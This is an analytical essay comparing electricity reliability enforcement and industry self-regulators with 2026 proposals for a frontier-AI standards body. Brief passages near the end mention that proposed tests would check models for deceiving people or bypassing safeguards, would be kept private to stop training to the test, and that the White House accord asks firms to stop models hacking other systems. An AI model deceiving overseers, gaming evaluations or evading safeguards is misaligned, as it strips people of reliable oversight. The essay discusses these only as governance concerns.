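An industry commentator quoted in Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout* recalls that the 2003 blackout pushed reform into "hyper-speed mode". The law still took two years. An energy bill containing the reliability provisions stalled in the Senate in November 2003, partly over legal liability for a petrol additive. Congress enacted the provisions in August 2005 as part of the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

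Section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, requires all "users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" to comply with approved reliability standards. The bulk-power system includes the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it stable, but not local distribution lines.

A utility must obey NERC's standards because it uses the grid, whether or not it is a member of NERC. Resigning would not release it from them, as it might if the duty came from membership, which is why the law requires brokers to join FINRA. NERC also does not need the power to expel members, which would be hard to use against a company that supplies electricity to a city.

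The law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single organization to develop and enforce the standards, subject to FERC's approval. The organization had to be independent of the companies it would police while giving them fair representation. It also had to allocate its costs among electricity users and offer fair hearings before imposing penalties. FERC certified NERC in July 2006. The first 83 standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007).

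### From an audit to a penalty

NERC delegates most day-to-day enforcement to six regional entities, successors of the old councils. Each company registers for the functions it performs, and those functions determine which standards it must meet. Florida Power and Light's registrations, for example, included balancing authority, planning authority and transmission owner, as FERC (2009) noted in a case against the company. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment, so it has duties that a company owning only a wind farm does not.

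The regional entities learn of violations through audits, investigations and the companies' own reports. Self-reporting is often a sign of good faith, but audits probably prompt much of it. In one case that NERC (2019) sent to FERC, a company had reported all ten of its violations itself, most of them after receiving a letter announcing an audit.

The regional entity can use a simplified procedure for minor violations. More serious cases usually end in a settlement, which need not involve a payment. The City of Niles Light Department, a small municipal utility, admitted violations and paid $0, according to NERC's *Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty Consolidated Spreadsheet* (2019).

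NERC must then file a notice of the penalty and the record of the case with FERC. The penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day after that filing. During the first 30 days, the company can ask FERC to review the penalty, or FERC can start a review on its own initiative. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, or send the case back.

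FERC may also act against a company without going through NERC. It can do so even before a violation, if it finds after a hearing that the company "is about to engage" in one. A supervising agency for AI would need this power more than FERC does, and would need a faster procedure than a hearing.

### Large maximums, modest penalties

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. It began at $1 million. The government normally raises it each year with inflation, but skipped 2026 because a shutdown had kept it from collecting the necessary price data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

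Actual penalties are far smaller than these limits. The largest appears to be the $25 million that Florida Power and Light agreed to pay over a blackout in February 2008. A failed switch at one substation had set off a cascade of faults, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. FERC's enforcement staff and NERC investigated together, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) settled the case. The company also agreed to improve its training and compliance programme, but did not admit that it had violated any standard.

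In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its security standards, or about $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, but *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) cited industry sources identifying it as Duke Energy. The violations dated back to 2015, and NERC blamed a lack of engagement and accountability among managers, E&E News reported. NERC classed 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, according to GlobalSpec's *Utility hit with record fine for cybersecurity violations*. The previous record for security violations was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*.

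The compliance firm Certrec reports a more recent and even smaller penalty in *Duke Energy Renewables Services, LLC (DERS) Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6*. A Duke subsidiary paid $150,000 in 2025 for inaccurate equipment ratings at wind and solar plants, violations that lasted from July 2009 to December 2023. At the original maximum of $1 million a day, one violation could have drawn a penalty of up to $365 million for a single year.

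Some of this restraint is deliberate. Section 215 requires penalties to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to fix it. Leniency also encourages companies to report their own mistakes, which helps the regulator find a faulty rating before it causes a blackout. But the deterrent is weaker than the headline figure suggests, and much of the benefit may come from audits and compulsory repairs rather than fines.

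### Did enforcement make the grid more reliable?

Nineteen years of enforcement provide little evidence of whether it prevents large blackouts, because they are rare. Cascading blackouts that affected at least five million people struck the United States in 1965, 1977, 1982, 1996 and 2003, about once every eight years. Since June 2007 there has been one, in September 2011, when 2.7 million customers (metered accounts, each often a whole household) lost power in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. At the earlier rate, about 2.5 would be expected since 2007. If such blackouts occur independently, there would be a 29% chance of seeing one or none even if enforcement had no effect.

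There is also no clear earlier trend to compare this with. Hines, Apt and Talukdar found in 2009 that large North American blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Statistics on ordinary power outages are not much help either, because most outages start on local distribution lines, which section 215 does not cover.

The 2011 blackout is also some evidence against the standards. It began with the loss of a single line, which the grid should withstand under the N-1 criterion, and FERC and NERC staff found poor planning and monitoring much like that of 2003. The regional entity that enforced the standards in the West was then also responsible for monitoring the region's grid in real time, and it paid a $16 million settlement itself.

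Narrower measures look better. Utilities must report outages caused by trees growing into major transmission lines, and NERC now records a handful or fewer in a typical year. NERC's annual reliability reports also show a long decline in the rate at which protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, operate wrongly. Both problems contributed to the blackouts of 1996 and 2003. Utilities might have dealt with them after 2003 without enforcement, but the industry had received similar advice after 1996 and had not acted on enough of it, so enforcement probably contributed to the improvement.

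### The cold that the standards did not cover

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas. There was too little electricity to meet demand, so the state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days, and more than 200 people died. The cuts probably prevented a collapse of the whole Texas grid, so the operating rules helped somewhat. But no binding NERC standard yet required power plant owners to prepare their plants for freezing weather.

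After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that generators protect their equipment from the cold, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. After another cold spell in January 2018, staff called for a mandatory standard, which NERC was still working on when the 2021 freeze arrived. FERC approved the first version that August. Generators across the eastern United States failed in another freeze in December 2022, before the standard took effect in April 2023.

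Grid operators got through severe cold in January 2024 and January 2025 without ordering blackouts, and FERC and NERC staff reported that generators had prepared better. Two winters are a small sample, and the storms differed, but this improvement suggests that a binding rule achieved something the voluntary guidance had not.

A rule for power plants cannot solve the whole problem. FERC and NERC staff attributed 44% of the generator failures in 2021 to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, but Section 215 gives NERC no authority over gas wells. NERC and FERC also cannot use Section 215 to order new power plants or set standards for "adequacy", meaning whether a region has enough generation.

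An AI body could have the same difficulty if its release threshold listed particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A developer could comply with every item and still publish a model whose main danger was not on the list. NERC can add a standard before the next winter or the one after, but a new AI threshold would not affect weights already published.

### Why the conversion was possible

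NERC's standards became enforceable 22 months after the Energy Policy Act passed. NERC could move that quickly because it had decades of written policies and had rewritten them as more precise standards in early 2005, before the law passed. Utilities knew the rules, and auditors had some experience checking them, though it was patchy. If Congress had given the job to a new organization with no standards, it would have spent the first several years drafting them. Frontier AI developers have published safety policies that could serve as a starting point for standards, but they have not yet operated under a shared release threshold, even a voluntary one.

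A utility also cannot move its transmission lines to another country, and disconnecting from the grid would mean abandoning its business. This made it practical for Congress to bind everyone who uses the system. An AI developer does not depend on a shared physical network that a regulator could use in the same way, and people can copy published weights to any country with computers.

Perhaps most important, much of the industry wanted the law. FirstEnergy's failures had blacked out utilities hundreds of miles away, so a careful company had good reason to want binding standards for its neighbours. Mandatory standards also cost regulated utilities fairly little, because they can often recover the expense from customers. The task force had asked regulators to confirm that utilities could recover prudent spending on reliability. A developer that gives up the benefits of publishing its weights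 has no comparable way to pass on the loss.

Some AI companies might support a release law to gain a competitive advantage. A ban on publishing the most capable weights would barely affect developers that already keep theirs closed, and it could weaken a rival such as Meta. The electricity industry faced a similar temptation, and the task force warned against using reliability requirements as a "smokescreen for noncompetitive practices". Congress addressed this risk in section 215, which requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition.

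## Industry bodies that enforce rules without a statute

FINRA and NERC can penalize unwilling companies because Congress passed laws that make it hard for those companies to opt out. A body for AI developers might have to begin without such a law. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and the companies that verify the identity of websites have all worked under private rules that no statute required them to accept. Enforcement of these rules has ranged from strict to almost nonexistent, depending in large part on what a company loses when others stop dealing with it.

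### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This was in their own interest, because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes how INPO pushed an industry with appalling safety practices to change.

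No law requires a utility to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but every operator of a US nuclear plant is a member. Around 2010, its members included 26 utilities with 104 reactors, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

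INPO inspects each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two weeks writing up its findings. Roughly a third of the team are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. When the commission reported, about 40% of plants had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4.

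Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's rating. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the group. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. The public never learns the ratings, but each executive's peers do, and their opinion matters to him or her. They may also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

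Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants and the cost of outages, and it charges less for plants with top ratings. It also requires each policyholder to belong to INPO or show that it has arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had tried the second option, and the commission expected NEIL's board to move quickly towards ending coverage for any that did. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so a utility that left INPO and lost its coverage could also be breaking those rules.

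The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses every plant and can close any of them. It meets with INPO four times a year, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of these pressures. INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that its performance was declining. A year later they rated the plant 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met him privately, a small team returned to check on progress, and the company drew up improvement plans. In late 1986, after another inspection, INPO improved the rating to 4.

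The plant's first rating of 5 did not trigger a shutdown, although the oil-spill commission describes a 5 as doing so. The NRC closed the plant more than a year later.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. When their complaints to management got nowhere, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987 because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In interviews afterwards, witnesses alleged that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Some had played video games, and on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's inspectors had visited five months before the shutdown and reported a slight improvement.

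The oil-spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate does not credit INPO with it in his own chronology. INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's permission to restart it. At the chief executive's request, INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on a recovery plan. The company blamed mostly the operators in its plan, which it sent to the NRC in August 1987 without properly consulting the panel. INPO inspected again in September and rated the plant 5 again.

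On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's directors. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at head office. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to the NRC's chairman.

Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and accepted management's responsibility for the failures (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. The chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology that the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled largely from newspapers. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million and let the plant restart in April 1989. A company spokesman said the shutdown cost $300 million, which is 240 times the proposed fine.

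For more than two years, INPO told Philadelphia Electric's management what was wrong, with little effect. After the NRC ordered the plant shut down, one letter from INPO helped to remove the two most senior executives in about three months. INPO gave the company's directors detailed information they could not easily dismiss, but the pressure to act on it came from the shutdown order.

Over the following decades, US plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. World Nuclear News is an industry publication, and the NRC supervised the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some INPO inspections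 as too lenient and questioned whether a body can be impartial about the companies that pay for it.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive to police itself. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the disaster damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Companies had to take part to remain members.

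The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified what companies had to have in place but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. Companies graded their own progress and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature. The association could expel a member but had not done so, and one of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Expulsion might not have hurt much because, as Nash points out, companies can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it.

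In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that US facilities must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

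Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.40. This small difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the study, so that test had little power to detect a difference. Compared with the years before the programme, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two.

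King and Lenox suspect that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, so the careless ones faced less pressure.

All such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if New Jersey regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. Membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey regulators cannot touch. Differences in membership that arise this way depend little on the Louisiana plant itself, so they allow a fairer comparison with similar plants outside the programme. The method assumes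 that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make the Louisiana plant cleaner too.

In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. An earlier version with a smaller sample found increases of 7 to 9%, and only in some of its models. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

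The same two economists got a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. These estimates are too far apart to rely on either number, though both favour the programme. A plausible reason the programme did better on accidents than on pollution is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own staff, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution, so companies would want to follow advice on preventing accidents even without an enforcer.

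To make the programme stricter, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

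What the auditors checked may explain this. Vidovic and colleagues note in an earlier draft that certification required a company to have a system for setting and tracking environmental goals, but not to keep its emissions below any particular level. The penalty for failure had not become more credible either. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, associates effective programmes with both impartial evaluation and outside coercion by governments or campaign groups. Certification gave Responsible Care more impartial evaluation but added no outside coercion.

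### Certificates that browsers stop trusting

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank's web address. It relies on companies called certificate authorities, which confirm that an applicant controls an address and issue a certificate, a signed file that the site presents to each visitor's browser. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority that issued it is on a list of trusted authorities. Otherwise it displays a full-page warning, which businesses don't want their customers to see.

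Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft keep the most important lists of trusted certificate authorities. They agree on many of the common rules with the authorities in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum, but the Forum does not punish violations. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. An authority that Chrome drops can keep issuing certificates, but hardly any website will pay for them.

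Violations are unusually easy to find. Since 2018, Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs that anyone can search. The authorities must also publish reports on their own mistakes, and members of the public question them about the details in an open forum.

In January 2017, a researcher searching certificate logs found certificates that Symantec, then one of the world's largest certificate authorities, should not have issued. Google had already caught Symantec issuing unauthorized certificates for Google's own sites in 2015. Symantec said there were 127 new cases. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise its partner companies and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, which Symantec called an exaggeration.

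Rejecting every Symantec certificate at once would have disrupted a large part of the web, so Google phased them out. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Mozilla postponed rejecting the remaining certificates because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not replaced theirs.

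Entrust was smaller, and its offence in 2024 looked almost clerical. It had issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information, and it missed the deadline for revoking them because it did not want to disrupt its customers. In June Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later in the year. Mozilla and Apple followed. Existing certificates remained valid until they expired, so customers had time to move. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in 2025.

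Browser makers thus drove two established companies out of a line of business without the help of any court or regulator. The companies had few of the safeguards that brokers have. A broker can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC, but Symantec and Entrust had no higher body to appeal to. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it was judging competitors.

### When a body with no statute can bind

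None of these bodies could collect a fine from a company that refused to pay. The most anyone could do was cut the company off from something it needed.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Certificate authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can punish | The NRC can close a plant, and the insurer can raise premiums or end coverage | The trade association can expel a member | Each browser maker can stop trusting an authority |
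| Can a company leave? | Yes, but it risks losing its insurance | Yes, at little cost | Only by giving up selling certificates for public websites |
| Who sees violations | INPO's inspectors, and the NRC in serious cases | Mainly the company itself, and auditors since 2005 | Anyone who searches the public logs |

Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a rule and loses *L*, including any deposit, if others cut it off. Let *d* be the chance that those able to punish find out about a violation, and *w* the chance that they then act. On average, breaking the rule costs the company *d* × *w* × *L*, so the rule binds only if

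*d* × *w* × *L* > *g*.

If *L* is $100 million and both chances are one half, the rule deters violations worth up to $25 million, so a company that stands to gain $30 million will break it.

Because the terms multiply, a very low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. Responsible Care began with low values for all of them: companies graded themselves, the association had expelled nobody, and companies could manage without membership. Certification probably raised *d* somewhat, but this made little difference with *w* near zero. That would explain the disappointing results after 2005, although the studies did not test this directly.

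The value of *w* depends on what the punisher loses by punishing. A trade association that expels a member loses the member's dues and offends a colleague. Browser makers do not depend on fees from certificate authorities, and a website can usually replace its certificate within days. But they still moved more cautiously against Symantec, whose customers made up a large part of the web, than they might have against a small firm. King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" administer the penalties. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient with a member or to use a penalty against a rival, and they need to be well informed to catch violations.

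INPO's insiders were very well informed, and the NRC, an outside regulator, had the power to act on what they knew. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO is therefore only a partial example of binding rules without a statute. No law requires membership, but most of what a utility would lose by defying INPO depends on a federal agency. The browser makers come closer to a purely private case. They can enforce their rules without a law because every website needs to work in the browsers people use.

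A small *g* also helps, as it did when chemical companies wanted to prevent accidents anyway, but it can make an industry body look stronger than it is. Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that companies can free ride, benefiting from the industry's good name while leaving others to do the work. A body can have many obedient members and still be unable to stop the one company with a strong reason to disobey.

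For AI developers, *d* is the most promising term, since publication is hard to hide. *L* is the weakest. A developer that left a body such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in 2026, would keep its models and customers unless insurers, hosting sites or suppliers of computing power refused to deal with it. *w* would also be lower if members had to punish their own competitors. Philadelphia Electric, Symantec and Entrust all had problems for years before anyone cut them off, and a similar delay would defeat an agreement about weights. Without a law, a release agreement would most firmly bind the developers with the smallest *g*, those that already keep their weights closed.

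## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

A self-regulatory body without legal backing has little power to stop a developer that wants to publish its weights. Most people who proposed an AI self-regulator in 2026 expected Congress or the White House to provide that backing. By September neither had, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start one without them.

### Thomas's supervised SRO

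Thomas (2026) published the first of these designs, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, in April, while he was a law student at Harvard. He starts from the competitive pressure on any developer that spends longer on safety. He wants Congress to create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join a single self-regulatory organization. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, which every major lab except xAI had already joined.

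Thomas illustrates the process with a model that scores above a set level on the Forum's test of biological risk. The developer must then run more safety tests and submit the results before deploying it. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it deploys without finishing the process, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company, and in extreme cases a company could lose the right to operate. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could sue to suspend the model.

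This comes closer than any of the later industry proposals to a release threshold with a penalty attached. But Thomas assumes that the developer can switch the model off. After a weight release, nobody can suspend the copies other people have downloaded, so only the fine and the bar would remain.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) proposes that, for now, the body admit any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. (A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many.) Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer meant to use them only internally. Enforcement staff, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit the developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

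Thomas also moved the heaviest penalties to the agency, which would handle major violations that call for suspensions or substantial fines. The SRO would order extra testing of a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. This improves on the April version, because an SRO with a dozen members would find it hard to punish one of them severely. The agency could also ask the SRO to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate.

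He expects the members to want enforcement because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so someone will always gain when it is enforced against a rival. The NASD's market makers wanted rules enforced, though mainly against firms that threatened their profits.

### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June with a proposal for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A government agency would supervise FARO and could veto its decisions. Companies would become members by developing a frontier model. Google accepts 10²⁶ operations as an initial threshold for frontier models, but wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

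In the near term, a FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would assess each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Audits against shared standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some.

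This first stage changes very little for weight release. A developer whose framework allowed it to publish a dangerous model's weights could do so and truthfully attest that it had followed the framework. Google's own framework lets the company weigh the benefits of publishing weights against the risks. In describing the FARO, Google mentions weights only as something a developer should protect from unauthorized modification or transfer before release.

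In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a standards body that would test the models themselves. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help in areas that affect national security. A model would count as frontier-class if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, and would check for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. At first the body would consult AI developers when designing the tests. Eventually it would write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

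Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis writes that the framework could apply to open and closed models from any country, and he wants open-source representatives on the board. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. He does not describe a penalty for releasing a model that has not passed, or give a date or criterion for making the tests compulsory.

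### How the federal plan stalled

The Trump administration was already testing models under a looser arrangement. An executive order in June set up voluntary reviews of frontier models' cyber capabilities and directed the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for them. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that under the resulting framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted commercial partners. The government uses that time to assess whether people could use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Developers can decline to take part, and the review gives the government no power to refuse a release.

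The administration sometimes departed from the voluntary approach. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan would have given a larger role in setting standards to the AI companies and to Wall Street, which worried about cyberattacks.

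The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in mid-July, but it was still unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who still had influence with the president, blamed the success of a new Chinese model on America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models.

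Opposition also came from inside the industry. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. 李佳 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since officials with doubts could cite the opposition of two prominent technology executives.

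Both men had commercial reasons to object. Meta was planning to publish weights, and NVIDIA sells chips to companies that train and run models, so neither company had much to gain from a body that might slow releases. Their objections could still be valid, but their opposition meant that the federal plan lacked the broad industry support that NERC's legislation had before 2005.

After the draft stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, so the companies had little reason to wait for the government to act.

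### SAFA

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking before mid-September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

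Nine days later, the plan had a provisional name, SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, press coverage had not indicated a launch.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could matter a good deal because some of them are loosely worded. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

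SAFA's planners had also not set out its enforcement powers, Stan reports, and they had not decided on membership. These are the two most important questions for a release agreement. 李佳 writes that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The table compares SAFA with the earlier proposals. An entry of "not settled" means that the plan's sponsors had not made a public decision.

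| Proposal | Who must join | What the body checks | Who can block a release | Penalties | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April and July | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous abilities, and the developer's practices | The SRO, with the agency behind it | Extra testing, fines, suspension, a bar on operating | US businesses could deploy only models that had passed |
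| Google's FARO, June | Developers of frontier models | At first, whether a developer follows its own framework | Not settled | Not settled | No separate rule |
| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores; voluntary at first | Cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities; deception | Nobody at first; later, the body, for the US market | None described, apart from exclusion from the market | Could follow the same rules as closed models |
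| Bessent plan, July | Not settled | Model safety, by tests not yet chosen | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| SAFA, September | Not settled; Meta probably outside the first round | Testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly covered later |

The proposals became weaker as they came closer to being carried out. Thomas could assume a statute because he was writing an article, but the companies had to design a body they could set up themselves within months, with no power to compel anyone. A voluntary start may be the only way to begin, and NERC had decades of voluntary rules to draw on when Congress acted. But the utilities that wrote NERC's early rules included nearly everyone who could black out the grid, whereas SAFA might begin without the large American developer most inclined to publish its weights.

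### The White House accord

Five days after the news about SAFA, Zuckerberg and Huang did sign something. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, also carries the signatures of Trump, Musk, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

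- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

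Companies in other industries use much the same arrangement to control financial risk. It has some value because a chief executive will find it harder to ignore a safety team that reports to a committee of directors. But every layer except the auditor sits inside the company, and the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not whether its decision to release a model was acceptable. Meta could satisfy all four layers and still publish the weights of a model that its rivals considered too dangerous.

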